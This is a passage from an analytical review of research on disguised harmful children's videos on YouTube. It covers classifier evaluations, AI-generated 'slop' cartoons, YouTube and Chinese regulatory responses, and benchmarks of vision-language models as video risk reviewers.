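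One reason may be that uploaders disguised their videos more carefully than their channels. For example, disturbing channels used more gaming keywords than suitable ones, and the biohazard emoji was the most common emoji in their descriptions. Only 3% of disturbing channels declared all their content "made for kids", compared with about 25% of suitable channels.

But the suitable group also included some of the largest children's companies on YouTube. Its median channel had 348,000 subscribers, compared with 9,700 in the disturbing group, and the suitable channels' descriptions often contained copyright and trademark symbols. The classifier may have partly learned to tell established companies from small uploaders. If so, it would wrongly flag harmless amateur channels. The surfaces of the two groups differed in this study too, and the classifier's success depended on that difference.

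### From four labels to two

Papadamou and colleagues wanted a more accurate classifier for measuring how common these videos were. They merged suitable and irrelevant videos into an "appropriate" class of 3,449, and disturbing and restricted videos into an "inappropriate" class of 1,348. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 84.3%.

Much of that rise came from merging four labels into two, which made the task easier. Confusing a nursery rhyme with a pop video no longer counted as a mistake, nor did confusing a disturbing cartoon with an adult film. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 40.4% with four labels and 71.9% with two. The classifier made about 40% fewer mistakes than that baseline with four labels and about 44% fewer with two, a small improvement.

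Merging the categories also mixed disguised harm with undisguised harm. Nearly a third of the inappropriate videos were restricted ones, which by definition did not target toddlers. The team found these by sampling videos that YouTube had already age-restricted. Catching them counts toward a classifier's accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the classifier can catch a violent cartoon that looks like Peppa Pig. Merging did not make disturbing cartoons any easier to separate from suitable ones.

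The published precision and recall are probably averages over the two classes. If so, combining them with the accuracy implies that the classifier caught nearly all the inappropriate videos but also flagged about 22% of the appropriate ones, and that over a third of its flags were wrong.

### Measurements on YouTube

Only 20.5% of the study's disturbing videos were gone from YouTube by May 2019. This is the study's most solid finding about YouTube because people had labelled those videos by hand, so it doesn't depend on the classifier. YouTube had age-restricted 6.9% of the ones still online. Two years later, *YouTubers Not madeForKids* found that 58.8% of the disturbing videos were still reachable and that YouTube had terminated only 28.5% of the channels behind them.

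Papadamou and colleagues simulated a toddler clicking at random to estimate how often a child might come across such a video. Their program searched YouTube for a phrase, opened one of the top ten results and followed random recommendations for up to ten steps. It did this 100 times for each phrase, and the two-label classifier scored every video the program opened.

The chance of encountering at least one inappropriate video was 3.5% for Elsagate search phrases with the inappropriate words removed, and 1.3% for ordinary children's phrases. Most of the flagged videos appeared at the first step, so search may have contributed more than long chains of recommendations.

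These percentages depend on the classifier's accuracy, and the team's own checks suggest that it missed many disturbing videos. They reviewed all 338 videos that it had flagged during the simulation and found that 286 (84.6%) were disturbing. They also reviewed 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed, and 1.6% of those were disturbing. If that rate holds for all the videos it passed, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos and caught only about 9% of the disturbing videos it checked.

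The estimate is rough because 1.6% of 300 is only about five videos. But even if the true rate were 0.5%, the classifier would have missed three times as many as it caught, so the 3.5% figure is probably much too low. If 1.6% of the videos along the way were disturbing, a child who watched ten in a row would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one.

This is hard to reconcile with the classifier's results on the labelled videos. If it had wrongly flagged 22% of appropriate videos in the wider collection, it would have flagged roughly 50,000 of the 233,337 Elsagate-related ones, but it flagged only 2,447. The team may have used a much stricter threshold for the wider collection, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Whatever the cause, recall on the labelled videos was a poor guide to recall on YouTube.

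The simulation had other limits. Its Elsagate phrases came from a forum whose members looked for bad videos, so the results don't describe YouTube as a whole. Real toddlers don't click at random, and the team could not test YouTube Kids because YouTube gave researchers no way to collect videos from the app automatically. However, Bredius wrote in a 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology that inappropriate videos still appeared in search results and recommendations for children, sometimes at the top of the list.

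### Frames and motion

Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila (2019) argued in *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon* that an uploader could clean up a video's title and thumbnail and easily fool a classifier that ignores the frames. Their system analysed one frame per second, along with the motion data already stored in compressed video files, which records how small blocks of the picture move between frames. One classifier scored the frames, another scored the motion, and the system averaged the two probabilities.

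The team trained it on 2,685 cartoons downloaded in February 2018 and tested it on 609 more downloaded seven months later. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of Elsagate videos caught and the share of harmless videos passed, so guessing would score 50%. One version, which used a small network called SqueezeNet, scored 96.1% on the earlier videos but only 62.0% on the new ones. Another, which used a network called NASNet that the team had retrained on the cartoons, fell only from 95.3% to 92.6%.

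The 92.6% figure may be slightly too high, because the team used the new videos to choose between the two versions. SqueezeNet's results also show that a classifier can do very well on one batch of Elsagate videos and fail on the next, even if no uploader has tried to evade it.

But this study also did not control for how the videos looked. All the Elsagate videos came from channels that Reddit users had reported, and the harmless ones came from official channels such as Cartoon Network and Disney Channel. The label depended on the channel, not on what happened in each video. Official cartoons have professional animation, so a classifier could get a high score by recognising low-budget animation, without detecting anything harmful.

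The mistakes suggest that this is partly what happened. All the networks wrongly flagged some harmless videos whose colours or movement resembled Elsagate. They also passed some videos from reported channels in which the familiar characters did nothing grotesque, and which were in a sense mislabelled. Most of the other errors involved nursery rhymes and counting songs, which appeared in both groups and which Ishikawa and colleagues distinguished mainly by production quality.

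The team also tried starting from a network trained on real-life pornography, hoping it would recognise sensitive content in cartoons. It scored 94.8%, slightly below the 96.1% of the same network first trained on ordinary images. Training on undisguised sexual content gave no overall advantage here, though this is weak evidence.

Cheap animation may still be a useful warning sign for platforms if the makers of harmful videos consistently produce worse cartoons than Disney does. But it will stop being useful once they can make good-looking cartoons cheaply, and until then a filter that relies on it will penalise harmless amateurs.

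### Subtitles and sound

Researchers next added information from outside the images. Le, Tandon and Oinar's 2022 system, Samba, combined metadata with subtitles. In principle, this helps catch a video that has a harmless title but is full of threats or swearing. However, Khan, Qaisar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Malicious or Benign?* that subtitles don't capture music or sound effects, so a video could be full of disturbing noises and still pass the classifier. Subtitles would be especially unhelpful for the Webs & Tiaras superhero videos, which had no dialogue.

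Khan and colleagues also checked a few videos from Samba's collection by hand. They found that most of the inappropriate ones were not cartoons at all but news, Hollywood films and television shows. If that holds for the whole collection, Samba's test didn't hold the surface constant, because telling a Hollywood film from a nursery rhyme takes no understanding of disguised harm. (Khan and colleagues were promoting a rival collection, so they had a reason to look for faults.)

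Their own collection was closer to a like-for-like test. They found 32 "malicious" channels through searches such as "scary peppa" and cut videos from these and from ordinary children's channels into ten-second clips. They had someone watch each clip and fill in a checklist, rather than labeling it by its channel. The checklist covered violence, obscenity and scary characters, but also fast repetitive motion and sounds such as screaming, gunshots and loud music.

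The malicious channels supplied 1,281 clips and the ordinary channels supplied 594. The annotators judged only 519 clips malicious and 1,046 harmless, and the team excluded the other 310. Even if every clip from the ordinary channels was harmless, the other 452 harmless clips must have come from malicious channels. Many harmful and harmless clips therefore shared the same makers, and probably the same characters and style of animation.

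The best classifier labeled 77.85% of the test clips correctly. If the test clips had the same mix of harmless and malicious clips as the whole collection, labeling every clip harmless would have scored about 67%. Under the same assumption, the published precision and recall are consistent with the 77.85% accuracy only if they were calculated for the harmless clips. In that case, the classifier caught about 60% of the malicious clips.

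The fall in accuracy from above 90% to below 80% may be partly due to good and bad videos looking alike, but there are other good explanations. The collection was small, and the classifier scored 97.93% on its training clips, so it had probably memorised many of them. It also received only eight frames per clip and no sound, even though a scream or a gunshot was enough to make a clip malicious, so some clips were impossible to classify correctly from the pictures.

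Khan and colleagues could have tested the classifier on clips from the malicious channels alone. This would have compared hundreds of harmful clips with hundreds of harmless ones that looked similar, but they reported only the combined score.

Some of the same researchers later added sound, in *Enhanced Multimodal Content Moderation of Children's Videos using Audiovisual Fusion* (2024). They were concerned about videos that look harmless but have unsuitable audio, which a picture-only filter can't catch. Such videos fit the mimicry pattern. A like-for-like test would compare videos that look the same but differ in whether the soundtrack is harmful.

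*SNIFR* (2025) reported that models detected content harmful to children better when they used sound as well as pictures. Newer work, such as *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026), studies AI-generated videos and uses vision-language models as reviewers.

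## AI-generated cartoons for children on YouTube in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, people were using generative AI to make violent cartoons in a children's style. WIRED reported in *Dozens of YouTube Channels Are Showing AI-Generated Cartoon Gore and Fetish Content* that searches for innocent terms like "minions", "Thomas the Tank Engine" and "cute cats" turned up such videos. In one, a Minion (a small yellow creature from the *Despicable Me* films) falls into a sewer, mutates into a monster with bloody teeth and eats a child. In others, kittens go hungry and their parents beat them. Sexualised versions of Elsa also reappeared. Android Authority compared the videos to the body horror of David Cronenberg's films.

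The Minion video came from a channel called Go Cat, which described itself as a fun channel for kids. Its description and characters looked harmless, and the harmful content was obvious to anyone who watched. That fits the mimicry pattern, but it doesn't show that the harmless appearance got the video past a filter. WIRED did not compare these cartoons with equally gory videos that weren't presented as children's videos, and nobody outside YouTube knows how its classifiers scored them.

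After WIRED asked about the channels, YouTube terminated two of them, stopped three others from earning money and removed some videos under its child safety policy. But linked channels still carried copies of the same videos, and Go Cat stayed online with the same description. YouTube told WIRED that its terms forbid banned users from opening new channels. YouTube spelled out that rule in its policy log in 2023, and under it the company can also terminate the new channel.

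A harmless appearance is a poor explanation for the surviving copies. Reposts should be the easiest videos to catch, because hash matching doesn't depend on whether a video looks harmless. Perhaps YouTube hadn't fingerprinted the originals, the uploaders had altered the copies, or a reviewer had decided the copies could stay up. In each case, the failure came after a person had pointed YouTube to the material.

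### The New York Times investigation

In February 2026, The New York Times published a larger investigation, *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, in which Arijeta Lajka reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended alongside children's programmes. Over several weeks, the newspaper opened a private browser at different times of day and watched videos from popular channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel. It then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, for 15 minutes at a time.

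The reviewers checked each video by hand. Some had YouTube's label for synthetic content, and others had warped backgrounds or other visible errors. The reviewers also used AI-detection software on the pictures and, in some cases, the music and voices. In one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals.

That figure describes a single session. The newspaper chose Shorts partly because most AI video tools make short clips by default, and that choice probably raised the figure. A private browser also has no viewing history, so its recommendations may differ from those on an iPad that a toddler uses every day. The investigation is good evidence that AI videos were common next to well-known preschool programmes, but it doesn't measure what share of children's viewing they made up.

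Most of the videos were strange rather than violent. Four seconds into a version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. In another clip, animals form out of paint in a glass of water and grow mermaid tails. None of the videos ran longer than about 30 seconds, and many came from channels that claimed to teach toddlers the alphabet or the names of animals. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, called the videos "just attention capture" and worried that the most fantastical ones would overload a small child.

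One video, which was closer to Elsagate, showed people or other creatures chasing animals and injecting them with a syringe, after which the animals changed colour. YouTube removed it for violating child safety policies, but Lajka found similar videos still on the same channel. The newspaper had also sent YouTube five example channels and three very realistic AI videos from YouTube Kids. YouTube stopped the five channels from earning advertising income, blocked them from YouTube Kids and removed the three videos from the app.

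### The letter of April 2026

On 1 April 2026, the American children's advocacy group Fairplay sent an open letter asking the heads of YouTube and Google to protect children from "AI slop", a common name for low-quality, mass-produced AI material. According to Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), 135 organisations and 102 individual experts signed it, including the American Federation of Teachers and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. News stories sometimes credit the letter to more than 200 organisations instead.

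Fairplay wanted YouTube to label all AI-generated content, keep it out of YouTube Kids and ban it from videos marked "made for kids" on the main site. It also wanted YouTube to stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18 and to let parents turn it on or off. Fairplay also called for an end to investment in AI videos for children. Google had just invested $1 million in Animaj, a studio that makes them.

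The letter's statistics are weaker than they look. Its claim that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content seems to generalize from the Times's single session. The letter also says that 21% of all new users' recommended Shorts contained AI slop. The same figure appears in the *AI Slop Report* from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. Kapwing opened one new account, scrolled through 500 Shorts and counted 104 as AI-generated. It also counted 165 as "brainrot", its word for compulsive nonsense that is often, but not always, made with AI. These counts are the source of the widely repeated claim that "21–33%" of YouTube's feed is slop. One account on one occasion can't support a claim about all new users, and Kapwing published no procedure for deciding doubtful cases.

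Fairplay's claim that the top AI slop channels aimed at children earn over $4.25 million a year has a similar problem. Kapwing's estimate for a single Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, was $4,251,500. That channel shows a realistic monkey in human situations, and Kapwing doesn't describe it as a children's channel. Kapwing multiplied views by an average advertising rate, so the real income could be very different.

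Fortune published YouTube's reply in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026). A spokesperson said that YouTube limits AI-generated content in the Kids app to "a small set of high-quality channels", that parents can block channels, and that the company was developing AI labels for the app, though he gave no date for them. He also said that the 15 channels in the Times article weren't on YouTube Kids. But YouTube had blocked five channels from the app only after the Times asked about them, so the 15 channels' absence in April is weak evidence of what children could find there in February.

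Rachel Franz of Fairplay compared the AI-generated cartoons with Elsagate. She told Fortune that YouTube's removal of 150,000 videos in 2017 showed it could find and remove such material at scale, but that it was now taking "a Band-Aid approach" and acting mainly on channels that reached the press. Her claim about the press fits what happened after both investigations. Her argument from the 2017 removals assumes that the two sets of videos are alike, and they mostly aren't.

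### Violent cartoons and incoherent ones

Press coverage and campaign material often group two kinds of video together. Some AI cartoons, like Go Cat's Minion video, look child-friendly but contain violent or sexual material. Many more are incoherent, badly made or factually wrong, but contain no such hidden material. In Fairplay's press release, one signatory warned that benign-looking animations can turn out to be sexual or violent, while most of the others complained about distorted reality and lost attention.

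The Elsagate comparison applies to the violent and sexual cartoons, but not to the horse with arms. The horse looks odd from the first few seconds, and even a perfect detector of violence and sex wouldn't flag it.

Cartoons that claim to be educational but teach nothing deceive parents, who have good reason to resent it. But they don't fit the comparison with Elsagate, which predicts that a filter will miss something with a harmless appearance that it would catch elsewhere, because YouTube doesn't have a general filter for bad teaching. A cartoon that teaches false science is a harder case, because it resembles a proper lesson and leaves the child believing something untrue. Even there, a filter would need scientific knowledge to detect the error, and an obvious warning about the cartoon style would not supply it.

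The evidence of harm also differs. Few people need a study to decide that a toddler shouldn't watch a monster eat a child, but the case against incoherent clips rests on how small children learn. Developmental psychologists told Lajka that children benefit from clear stories and scenes they recognise, but that there are few studies of short videos and young children. The letter itself cites an "absence of evidence that AI slop is safe". OECD's *AI-Generated Videos on YouTube Kids Raise Alarms Over Child Development Harm* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, likewise concerns possible harm to the development of children under two.

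It is unclear how many AI cartoons are violent. Lajka described one with Elsagate-style violence in a review of more than 1,000 videos, but the newspaper wasn't counting violent videos and may have seen others. WIRED found dozens of channels with violent cartoons, but it was looking for them. Neither number gives a rate, and estimates of how much slop is on YouTube don't measure how much of it is violent.

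### What generation changed

AI has made children's cartoons much cheaper to produce. One of the counterfeit cartoon channels of 2017 had a team of about 100 people. By contrast, Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, told Lajka that she had taught herself to use AI tools such as Google's Whisk and Runway. She now makes animated animals and sing-along songs full time for her channel, Suno Kids TV. (Lajka reported nothing violent there. Hassan said that she was following the same model as other children's television, which also relies heavily on visual effects.)

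In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025), a maker of AI cat videos reported spending one to two hours on each and earning $9,000 in a month. At that pace, one person could make 100 videos in three to five working weeks. This suits the advice in online tutorials. In a discussion at the think tank Brookings (2026), one speaker described YouTubers who told their viewers to make nursery-rhyme videos "at scale and something will trend". Each video takes so little time that a maker can keep producing them even if nearly all of them fail.

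Some channels post several times a day, according to Lajka, but output alone doesn't explain their reach. Kapwing counted 2.02 billion views for the South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom from 140 videos, an average of about 14 million each. Bandar Apna Dost had slightly more views from over 500 videos, many of them variations on one set-up. YouTube's recommendation system still determines which of these videos people see, as it did in 2017.

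Cheap AI generation also makes crude animation a less useful warning sign for classifiers. Lajka found that some clips were already good enough that casual viewers would not notice they were AI-generated, although extra limbs and garbled text may make others recognizable for a while.

AI generation also changes how fast someone can replace a removed video. Hash matching can catch a repost but not a newly generated version of the same scene, even if the characters and story are almost identical. Neither WIRED nor the Times measured how quickly replacements appeared. Both found similar material still available after YouTube had acted, but some of it may have been there all along.

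Makers of AI videos also follow trends, as Elsagate uploaders did. The cat-video maker said his income rose sharply in May 2025 because he had added characters from "Italian brainrot", a set of popular AI creations that includes a shark in Nike shoes. AI lets makers follow the next trend within hours, and a filter trained on the old characters may work less well even if no one meant to evade it.

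### YouTube's rules

YouTube's rules now treat the two kinds of cartoon very differently:

| Rules | Cartoon for children with violence or sex | Incoherent cartoon without either |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety policy | YouTube removes it | Not covered |
| YouTube Kids policies | Not allowed | Not allowed if deceptive, sensational or a mash-up of unrelated children's themes |
| Payment rules | No advertising income | The channel may lose its income if it is repetitive or mass-produced |
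| AI labels | Not required for animation | Not required for animation |

The rule in the first row is the biggest change since early 2017, when YouTube had no equivalent. YouTube's *Child safety policy* now bans "misleading family content", meaning content that targets young children and families but contains sexual themes, violence, self-harm or other unsuitable material. One of its examples is a video with tags like "for children" in which cartoon characters inject needles. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first offence and may terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days.

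Permissive rules can therefore no longer explain most of WIRED's findings. The rule also makes child-friendly presentation part of the violation. A gory cartoon for adults may only need an age restriction, but it breaks the policy if its description says "for kids". A classifier built to enforce this rule should apply more scrutiny to the gore because of Go Cat's friendly description. If the description lowers the harm score instead, the classifier is working against the policy.

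The policy lists medical procedures among the unsuitable themes but makes exceptions for educational material, so a reviewer has to distinguish a cartoon that shows a frightening injection from one that prepares a child for a vaccination.

YouTube Kids has stricter rules. YouTube's content policies for the app limit the preschool setting to animation that is neither violent nor scary. Since 2022, YouTube has also excluded low-quality videos that use tricks such as keyword-stuffed titles to attract children. If enforced, these rules would keep out much of the nonsense of both 2017 and 2026, but YouTube acknowledges that people haven't reviewed every video in the app.

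YouTube's AI labels do little for cartoons. *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* set out YouTube's rule that creators must disclose realistic AI content but not "clearly unrealistic" content such as animation. In May 2026, YouTube made the labels for photorealistic videos more prominent and began to add them automatically when its systems detected significant AI use, according to its post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Any disclosure for animation still appears in the expanded description, where a two-year-old's parent is unlikely to look. A Mashable story reposted by Creative Collaboration reported that the new labels don't apply on YouTube Kids, partly because videos there have no descriptions.

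YouTube says that an AI label alone doesn't affect a video's recommendations or earnings. The label describes how a video was made, but parents have more need to know whether a cartoon contains a torture scene. Parents also still can't turn off AI content altogether. In November 2026, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) offered only partial measures, such as limiting time on Shorts.

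YouTube has done more to restrict payment. In July 2025 it renamed its rule against "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and made explicit that the rule covers mass-produced videos, which it said had never been eligible for payment. In March 2026 it barred advertising on shocking content, such as gore, that shows distressed subjects who appear young, "whether human or non-human". This wording would cover many of the videos of abused kittens that WIRED had found the year before, though YouTube didn't mention them.

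More rules followed on 16 July 2026. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) listed three types of content that can cost a channel its income if it posts too much of them: generic or template-based videos; off-putting or intentionally distressing material, such as staged rescues of animals in danger, whether or not the maker used AI; and AI-generated personas that discuss subjects like health and finance. The rules didn't ban AI videos, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026).

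YouTube also applies quality principles to children's channels. Its *Best practices for children's and family content* lists "strange use of children's characters" and mass-produced videos as examples of low quality. YouTube says that a channel that focuses heavily on such content may lose its income, and that it recommends good children's videos more.

These measures are suited to deterring makers who want money, such as people who watch the tutorials, but a video that earns nothing can still reach children, as in June 2017. The measures may also come too late, because a clip that takes an hour or two to make can pay for itself before anyone reviews the channel.

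### The January 2026 removals and their critics

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Kapwing then checked its list of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels and found that 16 had disappeared or lost their videos. According to Net Influencer, 11 were gone and five remained but were empty. Together, the 16 channels had about 35 million subscribers and 4.72 billion views, and Kapwing used estimated advertising rates to put their combined income at about $9.8 million a year. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) gave a higher count of at least 18 channels.

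According to many reports, YouTube "terminated" all 16 channels, but the owners of the five empty channels could have deleted the videos themselves. Reports also differ on which rule YouTube applied. Constantin pointed to the policy on inauthentic content, whose normal penalty is loss of income. Creator Handbook reported that YouTube tied the removals to its rules on spam and deception, which seem a more likely basis for deleting channels.

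The AI channels that YouTube removed were not known for disguised violence. One of the largest, Cuentos Facinantes, posted poor-quality videos based on the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball*. Another, Imperio de Jesus, showed quizzes in which Jesus had to give the right answer to defeat Satan or the Grinch. The removals show that YouTube will act against very popular AI channels, but not that it has become better at finding violent cartoons with friendly titles. After the removals, Tubefilter still found several AI slop channels among the 50 most-watched in the world.

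The human creators who complained about the crackdown make "faceless" videos, in which they never appear on camera. According to Constantin, YouTube's algorithm now favours channels with on-camera hosts, although the faceless format existed years before AI video. The creators also object to a new YouTube survey in which viewers rate how much a video feels like AI slop on a five-point scale. Some worry that the answers will be inaccurate, or that Google will use them to train its own video models.

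The complaint is plausible because the two groups look alike. Creator Handbook described the typical slop channel as a mixture of AI voice-overs, stock images, simple text and near-identical scripts. Videos by a careful human who narrates over stock images have many of the same features. The survey could make this worse, since viewers judge mainly by what they see and hear. Gioino's article repeats a claim from Fairplay's coalition that adults identify AI content correctly only about half the time. If that is close to right, a human-made video with a flat narrator could easily get a bad rating.

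But creators can't see why their views fell, and changes in taste or more competition could also reduce views. The complaints also concern mass-produced video in general, so we can't use them to estimate how often a filter for violent cartoons flags harmless ones.

### China's campaigns

Chinese regulators have defined the problem more broadly. On 1 January 2026, the National Radio and Television Administration began a month-long campaign against AI "mashup" videos, in which people use AI to alter existing works. The state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China launches campaign to curb abusive use of AI-altered videos* (2025) that the campaign responded to public concern about accounts that distorted, parodied or vulgarised classic films, television dramas and animated works. The targets included videos that distort the original characters or add graphic violence, according to MLex's summary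 of the official statement, *Chinese regulator plans monthlong crackdown on AI-manipulated videos* (2025).

A gory version of a well-loved cartoon fits that description, but protecting children was only part of the purpose. The campaign focused on adaptations of China's four great classical novels, stories about history and the revolution, and portrayals of national heroes. YouTube's child safety rule is based on whether a video is fit for the audience it targets. The Chinese approach also depends on whether the video is faithful to the original, so it can cover a parody that no child would mistake for the real thing. In 2017, YouTube explicitly wanted to leave room for that kind of satire.

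A second campaign in 2026, by the Cyberspace Administration of China, covers both violent and incoherent material more directly. An official announcement on gov.cn lists the use of AI to violate minors' rights among its targets. It separately lists "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with "muddled logic, harmful values, and distorted cultural narratives". "Muddled logic" fairly describes a horse hatching from an egg, but "harmful values" could mean almost anything the regulator dislikes, which makes it hard to define a false alarm.

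The internet regulator also planned to inspect the AI models, including their registration, safety reviews and the security of their training data. YouTube's rules mostly take effect after someone uploads a video, and by then the maker may have produced dozens more. Checks on the generator could stop some of these videos earlier, if makers use a model the regulator can inspect.

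## Tests of current models on AI videos that children see

Platforms receive too many AI cartoons for people to watch them all. Vision-language models could review some of them because, unlike the older metadata classifiers, they can analyse what happens in the frames. In July 2026, *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* tested several of these models on CAVSR, a collection of 605 AI-made videos.

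### 605 videos and 26 risks

Four researchers searched TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote by hand. They looked for videos with some sign of AI use, such as a visible "AI-generated" mark, that also had a tag like "children" or "early education". They began with 650 videos and removed duplicates, broken files and videos that turned out not to be AI-generated. (The removals they list come to 25, which would leave 625 videos rather than 605.)

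Three specialists in child education then listed what in such videos might harm a child of about three to six, using 26 specific labels in six broad categories. Working separately, each specialist gave every video all the labels that applied. The three then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

Many of the labels were for problems other than violence or sex. Two of the most common were "distorted biological appearance" and "body cognition error", which would apply to the horse with arms that The New York Times found on YouTube. Others covered dangerous behaviour that a child might imitate, missing safety cues, logical paradoxes and horror.

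The team scored the models mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of the model's labels that the specialists also gave, and recall is the share of the specialists' labels that the model also gave. Suppose the specialists give a video five labels and the model gives it four, three of which match. The model's precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 is about 0.67. The main scores pool the labels from all the videos, so common labels count for more than rare ones.

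Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, with 0.50 on the fine labels and 0.75 on the broad ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.39 and 0.59. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 0.24 and 0.42. Scores on the broad labels are higher partly because models don't lose marks for confusing two similar risks. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Google has released newer Flash models, so today's best models would probably do better.

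These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The other published results imply that a typical video has about five of the fine labels and nearly three of the broad ones. If so, giving every video every label would score roughly 0.3 on the fine labels and 0.6 on the broad ones, which would beat Qwen3-VL-8B on both and match GPT-4o on the broad labels. The fine label that Qwen3-VL-8B ranked first was right for 48% of videos, so it was not guessing. It probably scored so low because it gave too few labels.

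The collection also contains few harmless videos. At least one of Gemini-3-Flash's top three broad labels was correct for 91% of the videos, so at least 91% carry some risk label. Most uploads to a platform are harmless, and CAVSR provides little evidence of how many of those a model would wrongly flag.

CAVSR also can't be used to test directly whether a harmless appearance makes harmful content harder to detect, because it has no pairs of videos that differ only in appearance. Many of its labels describe things that a viewer sees at once, such as a two-headed cat. A model could therefore score well overall by spotting strange anatomy, yet miss a beating in a well-drawn cartoon.

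### Four agents and 64 frames

The team also tried to improve the small models by changing how they review a video. In its method, four agents share the work. All four use the same underlying model, but each has a different job:

1. The system takes 64 evenly spaced frames from the video. The vision agent writes a rough description of the characters, the action and anything suspicious.
2. The question agent looks up relevant rules written by experts, along with notes on similar videos from the past. It then writes questions that the pictures could answer, for example about dangerous actions or a frightening atmosphere.
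3. The vision agent answers the questions from the 64 frames.
4. The review agent judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, this agent suggests what to ask next, and the questioning starts again.
5. The summary agent combines the answers with the expert rules and writes a report for parents or teachers. The report lists the risks, their categories and their possible effects on a child.
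6. The system saves the description, the most useful questions and the conclusion to help it choose questions for later videos.

The team then tested Qwen3-VL-8B with only some of these parts:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | F1, fine labels | F1, broad labels | F1, broad labels weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| With expert rules | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| With repeated questioning | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
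| With both | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

With the full method, this small model did better than GPT-4o. Gemini-3-Flash did even better without the method, which the team did not try on it.

The team concluded that the questioning mattered most because it uncovers more evidence. That is reasonable for the fine labels, where questioning alone added 0.19 and the rules alone 0.12. But on the broad labels, the rules alone did almost as well as questioning alone, and they did best of all when every label counted equally. Written rules give the model no new evidence from the video. Much of its original weakness must therefore have come from lacking a definition of risk, or from giving too few labels, rather than from missing what was in the video.

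Both parts could in principle help the model detect disguised harm, because they make it check for specific kinds of harm even when a video looks friendly. But these checks may also lead the model to label harmless videos as harmful.

### Brief scenes and a stiff pig

The team published four example videos, which show the kinds of mistakes that occur but not how often. In one, an impossible hybrid creature appears in an otherwise realistic scene with people. The original model missed the risk, while the four-agent version detected it through a series of increasingly narrow questions.

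In another video, a cartoon pig moves stiffly. The original model passed it, but the four-agent version flagged the movement as abnormal. The team attributed this to the question agent, which is strongly biased toward finding risks. The Elsagate comparison predicts this kind of false alarm, which could again affect amateurs most because their animation is often stiff.

Both versions failed on a third video because the important detail appeared only briefly and the sampled frames did not clearly capture it. Asking more questions can't help if the frames don't show the answer. In a 30-second clip, 64 frames are about half a second apart. In the 24-minute fake Peppa Pig episode from 2017, they would be more than 22 seconds apart, which would still catch a long dentist scene but could miss a short one.

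This kind of miss fits the mimicry pattern only loosely. Harmless content in the rest of the video does help the harmful part escape detection, because otherwise other frames would reveal the harm. But as with the metadata classifiers, the model never received the harmful content.

Giving models more frames of a video helps up to a point. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested models with questions about brief events, not specifically harmful ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 26.9% correctly with one frame per second and 38.3% with five, but slightly fewer with eight or 16. People also checked whether the frames given to downloadable models contained enough evidence to answer 300 of the questions. At eight frames per second they usually did, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly, so they also overlook things that are in the frames.

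*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) found a similar result on real TikTok videos. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human reviewers on 300 videos and found that the pictures helped. On a standard agreement scale, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.17 with only the caption and a transcript, 0.38 with the full video, and 0.42 with eight frames plus the caption and transcript. The model may have scored slightly lower with the full video than with eight frames because it received the video without the separate caption and transcript.

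In September 2026, Google introduced a possible remedy, a mode in which its Gemini models move around a video and load only the frames, sound and transcript they need. By default, the models process video at one frame per second, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to software documentation. The technology site tbreak reports that the new mode can resample interesting stretches at a higher frame rate and find split-second changes that the default misses. Its value for moderation depends largely on which stretches the model selects. If a harmful scene is short and everything around it looks like an ordinary nursery rhyme, the model may not resample it.

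### Applying written rules

After seeing harmful content, a reviewer still has to decide whether the rules forbid it. Under YouTube's policy, for example, a cartoon that shows an injection may be acceptable if the video is educational.

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on 2,166 images with accompanying text. It uses public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, split into 93 conditions. Some conditions concern what the picture or text contains, and others the setting or purpose. The paper also records how the conditions affect one another. For example, an educational purpose might cancel a ban, while an age restriction might only relax it.

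They gave ten models four tests. The first three scores below are F1 multiplied by 100, and the last is a percentage:

| Test | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the conditions that a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the conditions affect one another | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Judge the same case correctly in every context given | 35.4 | 84.2 |

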